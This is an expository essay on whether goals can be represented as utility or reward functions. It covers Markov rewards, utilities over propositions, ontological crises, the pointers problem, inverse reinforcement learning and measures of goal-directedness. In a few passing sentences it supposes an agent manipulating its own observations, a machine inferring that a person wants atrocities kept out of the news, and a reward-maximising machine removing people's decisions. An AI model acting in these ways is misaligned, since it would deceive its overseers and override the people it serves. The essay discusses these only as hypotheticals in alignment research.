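*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. It starts with preferences between lotteries over finite histories. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, histories have a utility function, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. This always works, but the reward may depend on the whole history, so calculating it may require a perfect memory.

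A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this axiom, adding the same first step t to two histories, A and B, must multiply the difference in their value by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. If γ(t) is 1, a person must not mind which history the extra step delays. They must be indifferent between a gamble with an even chance of "t, then A" or B and a gamble with an even chance of "t, then B" or A.

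Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function that represents them and has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step t and the empty history has a utility of 0.

The robot in the two rooms violates the fifth axiom. We want it to prefer right to left after a left turn, and left to right after a right turn. The axiom allows the first step to shrink or remove the difference between the two continuations, but not to reverse it. Anyone who wants a glass of wine only if they had none the day before violates the axiom for the same reason.

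We can remove the violation by splitting the second room into two states, "entered after going left" and "entered after going right". A Markov reward can then express the task. The same method made the choices of Maurice and of Allais's gamblers consistent. A limit on what rewards may depend on therefore rules something out only if we fix the states first. For a machine, we could base the states on the information it receives or stores, which we can check.

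Other tasks violate the original axioms. Suppose a delivery robot must make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Plan A makes 1 delivery and is exactly on budget. Plan B makes 3 but is 1 unit over, so A is better. Plan C makes no deliveries and is 1 unit under. An even chance of B or C is on budget on average and makes 1.5 deliveries on average. An even chance of A or C is also within budget but averages only 0.5 deliveries, so the mixture with B is better. The ranking of A and B reverses when we mix each with C, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that tasks of this kind can also violate continuity.

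Aversion to risk can violate the fifth axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a machine receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. If it is averse enough to variation in its total reward, it will choose 1 after getting 0, and 0 after getting 1. Its choice depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward can express the task unless the state includes that first reward.

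Later work has applied these results to more kinds of goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what a machine could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a reward function already excludes goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues and uses it to explain how open-ended evolution differs from the pursuit of a fixed objective.

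### Preferring simple functions

Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, accepts that for any policy there is a utility function that fits it. But he thinks utility functions can still be informative if we expect them to be simple. Assuming that an agent has simple goals and simple beliefs about the world leads to different predictions from assuming that it has a simple policy.

Suppose a commuter has driven over the same bridge every workday morning for a year. The simple policy "drive over the bridge" and the simple goal "get to work by nine" both fit all 250 journeys. If the bridge closes, the policy gives no useful prediction, but the goal suggests that the commuter will take the tunnel. Demski expects goals to predict what people do better than policies when the situation is unusual and people have time to think. He also suggests that the behaviour of highly capable systems will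 tend to fit simple utility functions. This is an empirical claim that could be false, and Demski isn't sure that any coherence argument supports it.

He doesn't think goals are always the better description. If someone has never told a lie, we might guess that their goal is to minimise the number of lies told by anyone. We would then expect them to tell one lie to prevent two others. Many honest people would refuse, so "don't lie" describes them better. We can turn this policy into a utility function over histories, but the function adds nothing to the policy.

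Simplicity rules out a great deal. A policy that assigned an arbitrary action to every possible series of 100 yes-or-no observations would need a table with more than 10³⁰ entries, which no real machine could store. But simplicity doesn't rule out the twitching robot, because "it always twitches" is about as simple as a utility function can be. What distinguishes the commuter is that a short description of the goal replaces a long list of instructions for closed bridges, traffic jams and flat tyres. For the robot, the utility function is no shorter than the policy. This comparison also answers the worry that human values are too complicated to count. They need only be simpler than the behaviour they explain. (How to measure simplicity is a problem for anyone who tries to infer a utility function from behaviour.)

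The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that even this supports utility theory. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, he argues, the theory handles sequential decisions badly. If outcomes are whole histories, we can construct a utility function for any behaviour, so he no longer knows what people who appeal to coherence are claiming about how real systems behave. Ngo agrees with Demski that simple goals and beliefs predict better than simple policies. But he counts this in favour of the everyday idea of a goal, because people explained each other's behaviour by goals and beliefs long before anyone proposed an axiom. The everyday idea also covers things that utility functions handle awkwardly, such as a refusal to lie or a wish to have different wishes.

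Demski replies that the everyday idea has no formal version to compete with utility theory, and that people who try to write one tend to end up with something like utility theory. Ngo accepts that formal work may eventually improve on everyday understanding, but objects to assuming that it already has. His example is behaviourism, which was more formal than everyday psychology but, in his view, less accurate.

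Some defenders of the coherence argument object to the construction because training that rewards later results would remove a preference for histories full of circular trades. Shah's supporters agree that this could happen, but reply that the argument then depends on how people train machines, and no longer on coherence alone. To predict that a system will seek resources, we need a reason to think it cares about results, and training that rewards results may provide one. The twitching robot's policy is as coherent as any other, but rewarding a machine for completed deliveries would not produce it.

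## Goals stated in concepts rather than complete descriptions of the world

To reward a machine for completed deliveries, we need a way to tell when it has completed one. People think about their goals in terms of things like parcels, friends and pain, but a complete physical description of the world might mention only particles. If a utility function has to assign numbers to such descriptions, it isn't obvious that someone who wants their friends to be happy has a utility function.

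### Reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a view that he thinks many people hold without spelling it out, and calls it *reductive utility*. It makes three claims:

- A world is a possible physical configuration of the whole universe, and beliefs are about which configuration is the real one.
- A utility function assigns a number to each world.
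- Given a description of a world, a computer program could calculate its number as accurately as we like.

Suppose the goal is human welfare, and a description of the world lists the position and speed of every particle. No entry is labeled "person" or "headache". The utility function must include a procedure for finding people among the particles, and another for working out how well their lives are going. Nobody knows how to write either procedure. This makes the goal very hard to specify, but the function could still exist.

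Two other consequences of this view are more troubling. Someone who knew every physical fact and everything that follows from those facts could have no moral uncertainty left about how good the world was. And whenever physicists replaced particles with something else in their theories, everyone's utility function would have to be redefined over a new set of worlds, even though most people would still want the same things.

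### A goal that no program can evaluate

The third claim excludes some goals that are easy to state. In Demski's example, you get 10 for pressing a button, whichever day you press it, and −10 if you never press it. We can write each possible history as an endless row of digits, with 1 for the day you press the button and 0 for every other day. A program that searches the row for a 1 will report 10 if it finds one, but if every digit is 0, it will search forever and never report −10.

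No program can avoid this problem. A program that correctly reports a number close to −10 for the row of zeros must stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. If a row's only 1 is in the 1,001st place, the program will read the same 1,000 zeros and report the same number, but the right answer is 10. By the same reasoning, if a program can calculate a utility function, events that come late enough in a history can make almost no difference to the function's value.

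A defender of reductive utility may be glad to exclude goals like this, because they can leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, so each day's delay brings a small gain. Whichever day you choose, the next day would have been better, but never pressing it gives the worst result.

Even so, the goal isn't vague, because it assigns a number to every history and we can write the rule in one line. Demski would rather have a theory that allows such preferences than assume that no rational agent has them.

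### Putting values on propositions

Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose rule gave "being in pain" a utility by averaging the utilities of complete outcomes. In the full theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, there don't have to be any complete outcomes. Utilities and probabilities both belong to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". If A and B are propositions that can't both be true, then

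U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The utility of "A or B" is therefore the average of the two utilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is.

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) uses the example of a swim, during which you may or may not get cramp. Suppose there is a 36% chance that you swim without getting cramp, which has a utility of 10, and a 4% chance that you swim and get cramp, which has a utility of −10. The utility of the swim is then (0.36 × 10 − 0.04 × 10)/0.4 = 8.

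The −10 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. If drowning has a probability of 0.1% and a utility of −400, and cramp without drowning has a probability of 3.9% and a utility of 0, the average is −0.4/0.04 = −10. We could divide each of these cases again, and Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided, so no proposition describes a world completely. Utilities at different levels of detail only have to be consistent with one another. You can value the swim at 8 without first calculating the utility of every outcome, as long as you would accept the formula's results if you considered the details.

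To derive these utilities and probabilities from preferences, Bolker assumes that a person's ranking of propositions is complete, transitive and continuous, so the derivation still doesn't work for someone with a preference gap. Two other axioms replace independence. Under the *averaging* axiom, if A is better than B and they can't both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them.

The *impartiality* axiom concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally likely. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is better or worse than both, and no two of them can be true together. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally likely, since otherwise C would count for more in one average than the other. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every such C.

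Averaging is much weaker than independence, because A and B keep their own probabilities when we combine them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method requires people to rank gambles with whatever probabilities we assign. Broome points out that some of these gambles are impossible, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that nobody has to imagine such gambles.

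### What the numbers no longer determine

Without those gambles, a person's preferences reveal less about their utilities. Suppose someone ranks propositions about tomorrow's weather, and we try to explain the ranking with two different sets of numbers:

| Weather | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 30% | 2 | 40% | 2 |
| Cloud | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
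| Rain | 30% | −2 | 20% | −4 |

With the first set, "sun or cloud" has a utility of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and "cloud or rain" has a utility of about −0.86. With the second set, their utilities are 1 and about −1.33. "Sun or rain" has a utility of 0 in both. The two sets therefore rank every proposition in the same order: sun, then "sun or cloud", then cloud and "sun or rain" tied, then "cloud or rain", then rain.

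We can't tell from this ranking whether cloud is halfway between sun and rain. A gamble between sun and rain would settle the question, but it is one of the impossible ones. With the first set of numbers, the person would find cloud exactly as good as a 1/2 chance of sun and a 1/2 chance of rain. With the second set, the chance of sun would have to be 2/3.

In general, we can replace U with

U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

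for suitable numbers a, b, c and d, if we change the probabilities at the same time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows only a change of zero point and unit, which is the special case in which c = 0. Bolker's theory becomes equally exact if there is no limit to how high or how low utilities can go, because any other value of c would then make cU + d zero or negative for some proposition. In the weather example, c is 1/6 and d is 1, so the second set of numbers is possible only if every proposition, however detailed, has a utility above −6 on the first scale.

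The utility of a proposition also measures how good it would be if the proposition were true, which isn't always a guide to what to do. Broome describes a person and their twin who must each act nicely or nastily without knowing what the other will do. The person gets 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only the twin is nice and 0 if only the person is. If they think so much alike that there is a 90% chance they will act the same way, "I act nicely" has a utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever the twin does, the person gets more by being nasty. Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but thinks it does no harm to a theory of value, since learning that you were going to act nicely would be good news.

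### Kosoy's objections

Attaching utilities to propositions lets Demski deal with the button without searching an endless history. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it will never press the button, a 1/4 chance that it will press it on the first day, a 1/8 chance on the second, and so on. The chance that it will ever press the button is 1/2, so its expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, the chance falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Each step takes only simple arithmetic. Because pressing the button is worth 10, the agent will press it immediately.

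Demski also doubts that humans have even an approximate utility function over worlds. He finds it much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, reviewed Demski's argument and found it weak. She agrees that defining people's preferences over the fundamental objects of physics is a mistake, but she thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to explain what language the propositions belong to and how an agent revises their utilities as it makes observations, and include useful proofs about agents that follow it. Bolker's axioms take the propositions as given. They relate the utility of a swim to that of a cramp, but they don't explain how someone who has never heard of cramp should begin to think about it.

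Kosoy also doubts that we need goals that no program can evaluate, since researchers don't yet understand the simpler, computable ones. And she argues that the button is easy to handle only because Demski chose convenient probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random before the first day, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can easily simulate this day by day. But the chance that the machine ever presses the button is the chance that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, a number no program can calculate.

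Demski hopes to handle such cases with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Roughly, an agent may revise its expectations in any way, provided that nobody can too easily exploit them with a Dutch book. Demski admits that if waiting brings a real benefit, such an agent might wait forever while coherently believing that it will press the button one day. He considers this a problem for the agent's designer, who would want a way to correct it.

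Demski later called his contrast between reductive utility and Jeffrey's theory "a false dichotomy", because he had combined several separate points. Someone could accept that worlds have utilities but deny that a program must be able to calculate them. We could also define a computable utility function over descriptions that mention friends and parcels instead of particles, though those descriptions might turn out to be wrong.

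### Carrying a goal into a new model

A system's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and that models temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, leaving its utility function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

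One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of what the agent observes, because its sensors stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might learn to manipulate its own observations. Instead, he keeps the old utility function and translates the new model into the old one. For each new state s, the translation gives probabilities for the old states t₁, t₂ and so on that it might correspond to. The new utility is then

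U_new(s) = P(t₁ given s)·U_old(t₁) + P(t₂ given s)·U_old(t₂) + … .

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other cells have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To find a translation, de Blanc's program searches for probabilities that let each model predict the results of moves and observations in the other as accurately as possible. It starts with a random guess and improves it step by step. Different guesses can leave it stuck on different answers, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. That result matched the two ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second cell, and the new fourth cell with the old third cell. It matched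 the new middle cell with the old second and third cells, with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

Other goals give less obvious results. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. The 0.5 comes entirely from the translation, since the agent never considered any cell half as good as its target.

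Even the goal of standing at the right end has more than one possible translation. In a corridor of four cells, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" have the same utility function because they describe the same cell, but in a corridor of five they describe different cells. De Blanc admits that standing one step short of the end might be just about defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The old utility function can't show which translation is right, because it is the same for both goals. The translation favours the right end because the agent can see when it is there.

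De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires that both models have finitely many states and that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same, and the calculation isn't feasible for large models.

### Attaching value to computations

Kosoy believes we can solve the problem of ontology and still keep a utility function. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, attaches value to computations instead of physical states. Roughly, a computation takes place if something in the physical world depends on its result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of 7 × 9, which takes place when someone enters it into a working calculator or arranges 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If happiness consists of certain computations in a brain, we can ask whether those computations take place, whether the world is made of particles or quantum fields. The utility function depends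 only on which computations take place, so it doesn't need to change when our theory of physics does.

An agent of this kind considers many physical theories, each with its own kind of state. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* uses the agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics to identify which computations physics carries out.

Kosoy and Appel think some absurd theories would become too plausible if each theory had a dictionary translating its states into familiar objects such as paperclips, though this approach might seem simpler. With such a dictionary, it takes only a few extra words to describe a world in which a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red. The agent gives more credence to theories with short descriptions, so it would take the theory describing this world too seriously.

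The original version of the theory led to the *monotonicity principle*, which implies that running more computations can never make the world worse. A selfish agent would have to consider its own death the worst possible outcome, and an unselfish one could never prefer the destruction of everything it cares about to a world full of suffering. Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have preferences that the principle rules out.

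*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle follows from the underlying decision theory, given some further assumptions. In that theory, an agent prepares for the worst case among its hypotheses. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changed the definition of the bridge transform so that the physicalist theory no longer requires the principle.

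That removes the main objection to Kosoy's solution, but someone still has to specify which computations amount to happiness, and this may be as hard as finding people among particles. For an agent that wants diamonds, Kosoy and Appel suggest that these computations are simulations of the physics we use to define diamonds. The theory also assumes that only computations matter, which might not hold for a collector who wants an original painting and wouldn't accept a perfect copy.

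### The pointers problem

A machine that helps a person has to translate that person's goal, rather than its own as in the cases so far. Wentworth describes this problem in *The Pointers Problem*. People care mostly about *latent variables*, which they infer instead of observing directly. For example, we infer that there are trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches our eyes. We also want our friends to be happy, and merely believing that they were wouldn't satisfy us.

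Suppose a machine tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures of other worlds show news reports about mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low. The machine may then infer that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

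The machine could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. But people can't predict all the consequences of an action, and may lack the concepts to understand it. Someone who lived before modern biology couldn't have understood a proposal for genetic engineering.

The problem is worst when a concept refers to something that doesn't exist. A person might value the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts to really be happy. If the machine uses this person's model of the world, it will make false predictions. But an accurate model contains no ghosts, so part of the person's utility function would have no input.

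Other concepts transfer more easily. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps us predict what others are like. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different view of the world could recognise this pattern. So a solution would need to include a way to determine whether a person's concept corresponds to anything in the world, and if so, to what.

Wentworth models a person as a coherent maximiser of expected utility, with no gaps or cycles in their preferences. The pointers problem can therefore arise between any two agents with different models of the world, even if both are rational. *Values* adds that agents may care about their own internal states, as people do about pain, so their models have to include themselves.

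### Thinking of new possibilities

People's concepts can also be correct but incomplete. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) describes a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island. The planner may never have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without considering which direction it would come from. Savage's theory uses a fixed list of states and outcomes, so it can't describe what happens when the planner thinks of something new.

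Dietrich gives each state of awareness its own utility function and probabilities, and uses six axioms to derive rules for moving between them. Under one rule, a change in awareness can change only the zero point and unit of the utilities of outcomes that stay on the list. Suppose the traveller who was choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam had never heard of Dublin. Hearing of it may change the utilities of all three cities, but Bangkok's must still be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Under a similar rule, events that stay on the list keep the same relative probabilities.

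These rules exclude some ways of forming utilities. Suppose someone divides possible prizes between $0 and $100 into four equal ranges and gives them utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, from lowest to highest. They then split the second-lowest range in two and renumber the five ranges from 1 to 5. The lowest range still has a utility of 1, but the two highest now have utilities of 4 and 5 instead of 3 and 4. Consider a gamble that gives a prize in either the highest range or the lowest. To give up a guaranteed prize in the second-highest range for this gamble, the person would have needed at least a 2/3 chance of the highest range before the split, but would need at least a 3/4 chance after it. This violates Dietrich's rule, because they have learned nothing about any of these three ranges.

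The rules are less strict about the outcomes someone divides. Suppose a person who has only thought about being "rich" begins to distinguish "moderately rich" from "very rich". If Jeffrey's formula applied across this change, the old utility of "rich" would have to be a weighted average of the two new ones. Dietrich calls utilities that meet this condition *classical*, but he doubts that people's utilities are classical. It is hard to see how someone could have averaged over outcomes they weren't yet distinguishing. Without this condition, the utility of "rich" may have been higher than the utilities of both its parts.

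For a person whose awareness changes, we therefore need a family of utility functions instead of one. Dietrich proves that we can't always choose the scales so that an outcome keeps the same utility as awareness changes. Because the rules connect the functions, we can still predict some of the person's future choices from their present ones, but not how they will value something they haven't thought of yet.

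### Vague or only hard to specify?

Many goals of this kind are hard to specify but not vague or incoherent. Someone who wants a stranger on another continent to be happy has a definite wish, even if they can't define happiness and will never learn whether the wish came true. The wish to preserve a forest also remains definite when we learn that trees consist of atoms, because the pattern we called a forest is still there in the atomic description. In such cases, translating the goal more accurately brings the utility function closer to what the person already wanted.

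A change of ontology can also reveal cases that a goal doesn't clearly cover. Suppose a fisherman promises to protect all the fish in a bay, thinks of whales as fish, and then learns that they are mammals. This fact doesn't settle whether he should protect the whales, but his reasons for the promise might. If he wanted to spare animals from pain, the whales are included, and if he wanted to preserve a traditional source of food, they may not be. But if he had no further reason and can't settle the question by thinking about it, his goal is vague about whales. A translation that gives the whales a precise utility would then add to the goal.

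We can represent such a goal with a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable translation. For the agent in the corridor, one function could give a utility of 1 to the fifth cell and another a utility of 1 to the fourth, with each giving 0 to all other cells. Using both, the agent prefers each of these cells to the first three but can't rank the two against each other. But the agent couldn't have written down this set while it believed that the corridor had four cells, because the two functions were then the same.

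## Inferring a utility function from what a system does

De Blanc's agent had a utility function that its designer could read. More often we see only what a person or machine does, and must infer what they want from it. Random mistakes make this harder, but they average out if we ask the same question many times, while systematic mistakes don't. Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes cake whenever they are hungry and fruit whenever they aren't. We would see the same choices whether they prefer cake when hungry and fruit otherwise, or always prefer fruit but give in to cake when hungry.

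### Planners and rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or that they choose better actions more often, as in the logistic model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make neither assumption. They explain behaviour with a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including all their biases and weaknesses. A planner and reward function fit the behaviour if the planner, given the reward function, produces the person's policy.

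At least four pairs fit the customer:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for cake when hungry and fruit when not, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for cake when hungry and fruit when not, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and picks cake when hungry, fruit when not | 0 for everything |
| Picks the sweetest food when hungry, and otherwise the action with the highest reward | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake |

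A machine built to maximise the customer's reward would have to use the right pair. With the first pair, it would bring cake when the customer was hungry and fruit at other times. With the second, it would do the opposite. With the third, it would have no reason to bring anything, and with the fourth, it would always bring fruit.

We can construct the first three pairs for any policy. The first uses the same method that made the twitching robot a perfect maximiser. Any reward function fits any policy, because we can combine it with a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward.

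Watching the customer for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the pairs still fit equally well. They also apply an earlier theorem about machines that have no information about the true reward. Whatever such a machine does, it falls short of the best policy under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

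Scientists can tolerate this kind of ambiguity. If two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one, even though no data can change their relative probability. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, contrasts this with preferences. The four pairs predict the same choices by the customer, but a machine that serves lunch must act on one of them.

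### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the first three pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000 lines. We can recover the policy from any pair that fits it by running the planner on the reward. If this takes 5 extra lines, every such pair must have at least 995 lines, because a shorter one would give us a program for the policy with fewer than 1,000. We can also turn the policy into any of the first three pairs by adding a few lines, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does". If this takes 10 lines, each of those pairs needs at most 1,010. Even a sensible explanation can therefore be at most 15 lines shorter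 than any of these three.

This is compatible with Demski's point that "get to work by nine" explains a commuter better than a long list of instructions. The short description still helps us predict the commuter. But the same short program can go inside a planner that ignores its reward, so that the planner works out how to get to work by nine while the reward is 0 for everything. This compresses the behaviour just as much, so we can't use compression to decide which part of the program to call the goal.

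Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and reversing both takes only a line or two. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair had a name one symbol long, but they would have to know the right pair first.)

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair we would consider right is probably more complicated than the first three. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner must include how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also include judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order in which we ask someone questions. None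 of this information is in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, because proving it would require defining a reasonable pair, which would nearly solve the problem.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the unwanted pairs. If we require only the reward to be simple, we get the planner that ignores it, and if we require only the planner to be simple, we get the one that always picks the highest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a combination that uses one of those pairs for half of all situations and another for the rest.

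### Assumptions that would settle it

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. We can't derive these from observation alone. We will explain the customer's behaviour with the fourth pair if we assume that hunger distorts choices about food, and with the first if we assume that hunger makes people want richer food.

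One such assumption is that a person's goal depends on both their decision and how they reach it. In the researchers' example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money, and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Either goal would explain her call, although the two rewards are exact opposites.

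Suppose we can read the program that Alice follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Alice seems to want money if she follows the first version and Bob if she follows the second. But we can conclude this only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is an estimate of that chance. The labels in a program may be misleading, and a brain has no labels.

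Even the right pair wouldn't settle how a machine should treat a person who makes mistakes. If the machine only maximises the reward it has inferred, it does best by taking decisions away from the person or by making the person plan perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

### Goals as tools for prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, which he calls taking the *intentional stance*. We could predict a chess program's moves from its code or the physics of its circuits, but an opponent will usually do better to assume that it wants to win and will look for a good move. A thermostat is so simple that assuming it wants the room at 20 degrees doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from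 its wiring diagram.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. We don't have to assume that the system pursues the function well. For each level of success, the method uses the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. For a single choice, these policies have the form

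P(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / [e^(β·U(a₁)) + e^(β·U(a₂)) + …],

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum covers all n available actions. The number β measures how reliably the system pursues U. If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more and more often. The score is then

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(a) − log(1/n)],

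where the average is over the actions the system actually takes. If there are several choices in a row, we add up their contributions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The prediction is best when β is log 2, which gives going towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average of log P(a) is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

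The score doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, because if we double all the utilities, halving β gives the same predictions. β can also be negative, so a mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The perverse planner therefore does as well as the perfect one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score, but we would then be assuming that the mouse isn't a very bad cheese-seeker.

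They also tested the measure on a simulated robot that crosses a grid of 40 squares beside a cliff. When the robot made more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero. In a second test, the robot moved as well as possible, but the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four along each edge. Its score for reaching the target fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the robot was trying to reach it. When the researchers searched for whichever utility function best predicted the robot's moves, the score stayed high. The robot always headed for the nearest target squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the one it was actually maximising.

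The last result shows that the goal that best predicts a system's behavior may not be its real goal. Similarly, a theorem in the paper shows that if a system can affect something only through certain intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for pursuing those steps as for pursuing the final result. For example, someone who can affect next week's events only through the state of the world tomorrow will score at least as high for caring about tomorrow as for caring about next week. So we can't use the measure to tell which of the two they want for its own sake.

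The score also depends on which features of the world the utility function can include. If it can include the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only in terms of chosen features, such as the mouse's position. A robot whose twitches don't affect those features scores zero. But a robot whose goal involves a feature nobody thought to include may also score close to zero, so the researchers treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as evidence that there isn't one.

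### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine putting the mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero. This is a problem if the score is meant to measure how much the mouse wants cheese, but not if it is meant to measure how much evidence the mouse's behaviour provides that it wants cheese.

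A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of the goal. The mouse that always reaches the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. In a grid with only one piece of cheese, the mouse would take the same path in all three cases. Each test can distinguish between only some of the possible goals. We could replace the cheese with bread to see whether the mouse still approaches it, but then we might wonder whether it would want the bread tomorrow, or in a different grid.

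Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that both want the cheese. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice then depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. Methods for handling this exist, but the calculation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it impractical to predict behavior from a goal in many of the settings where people would most like to do so.

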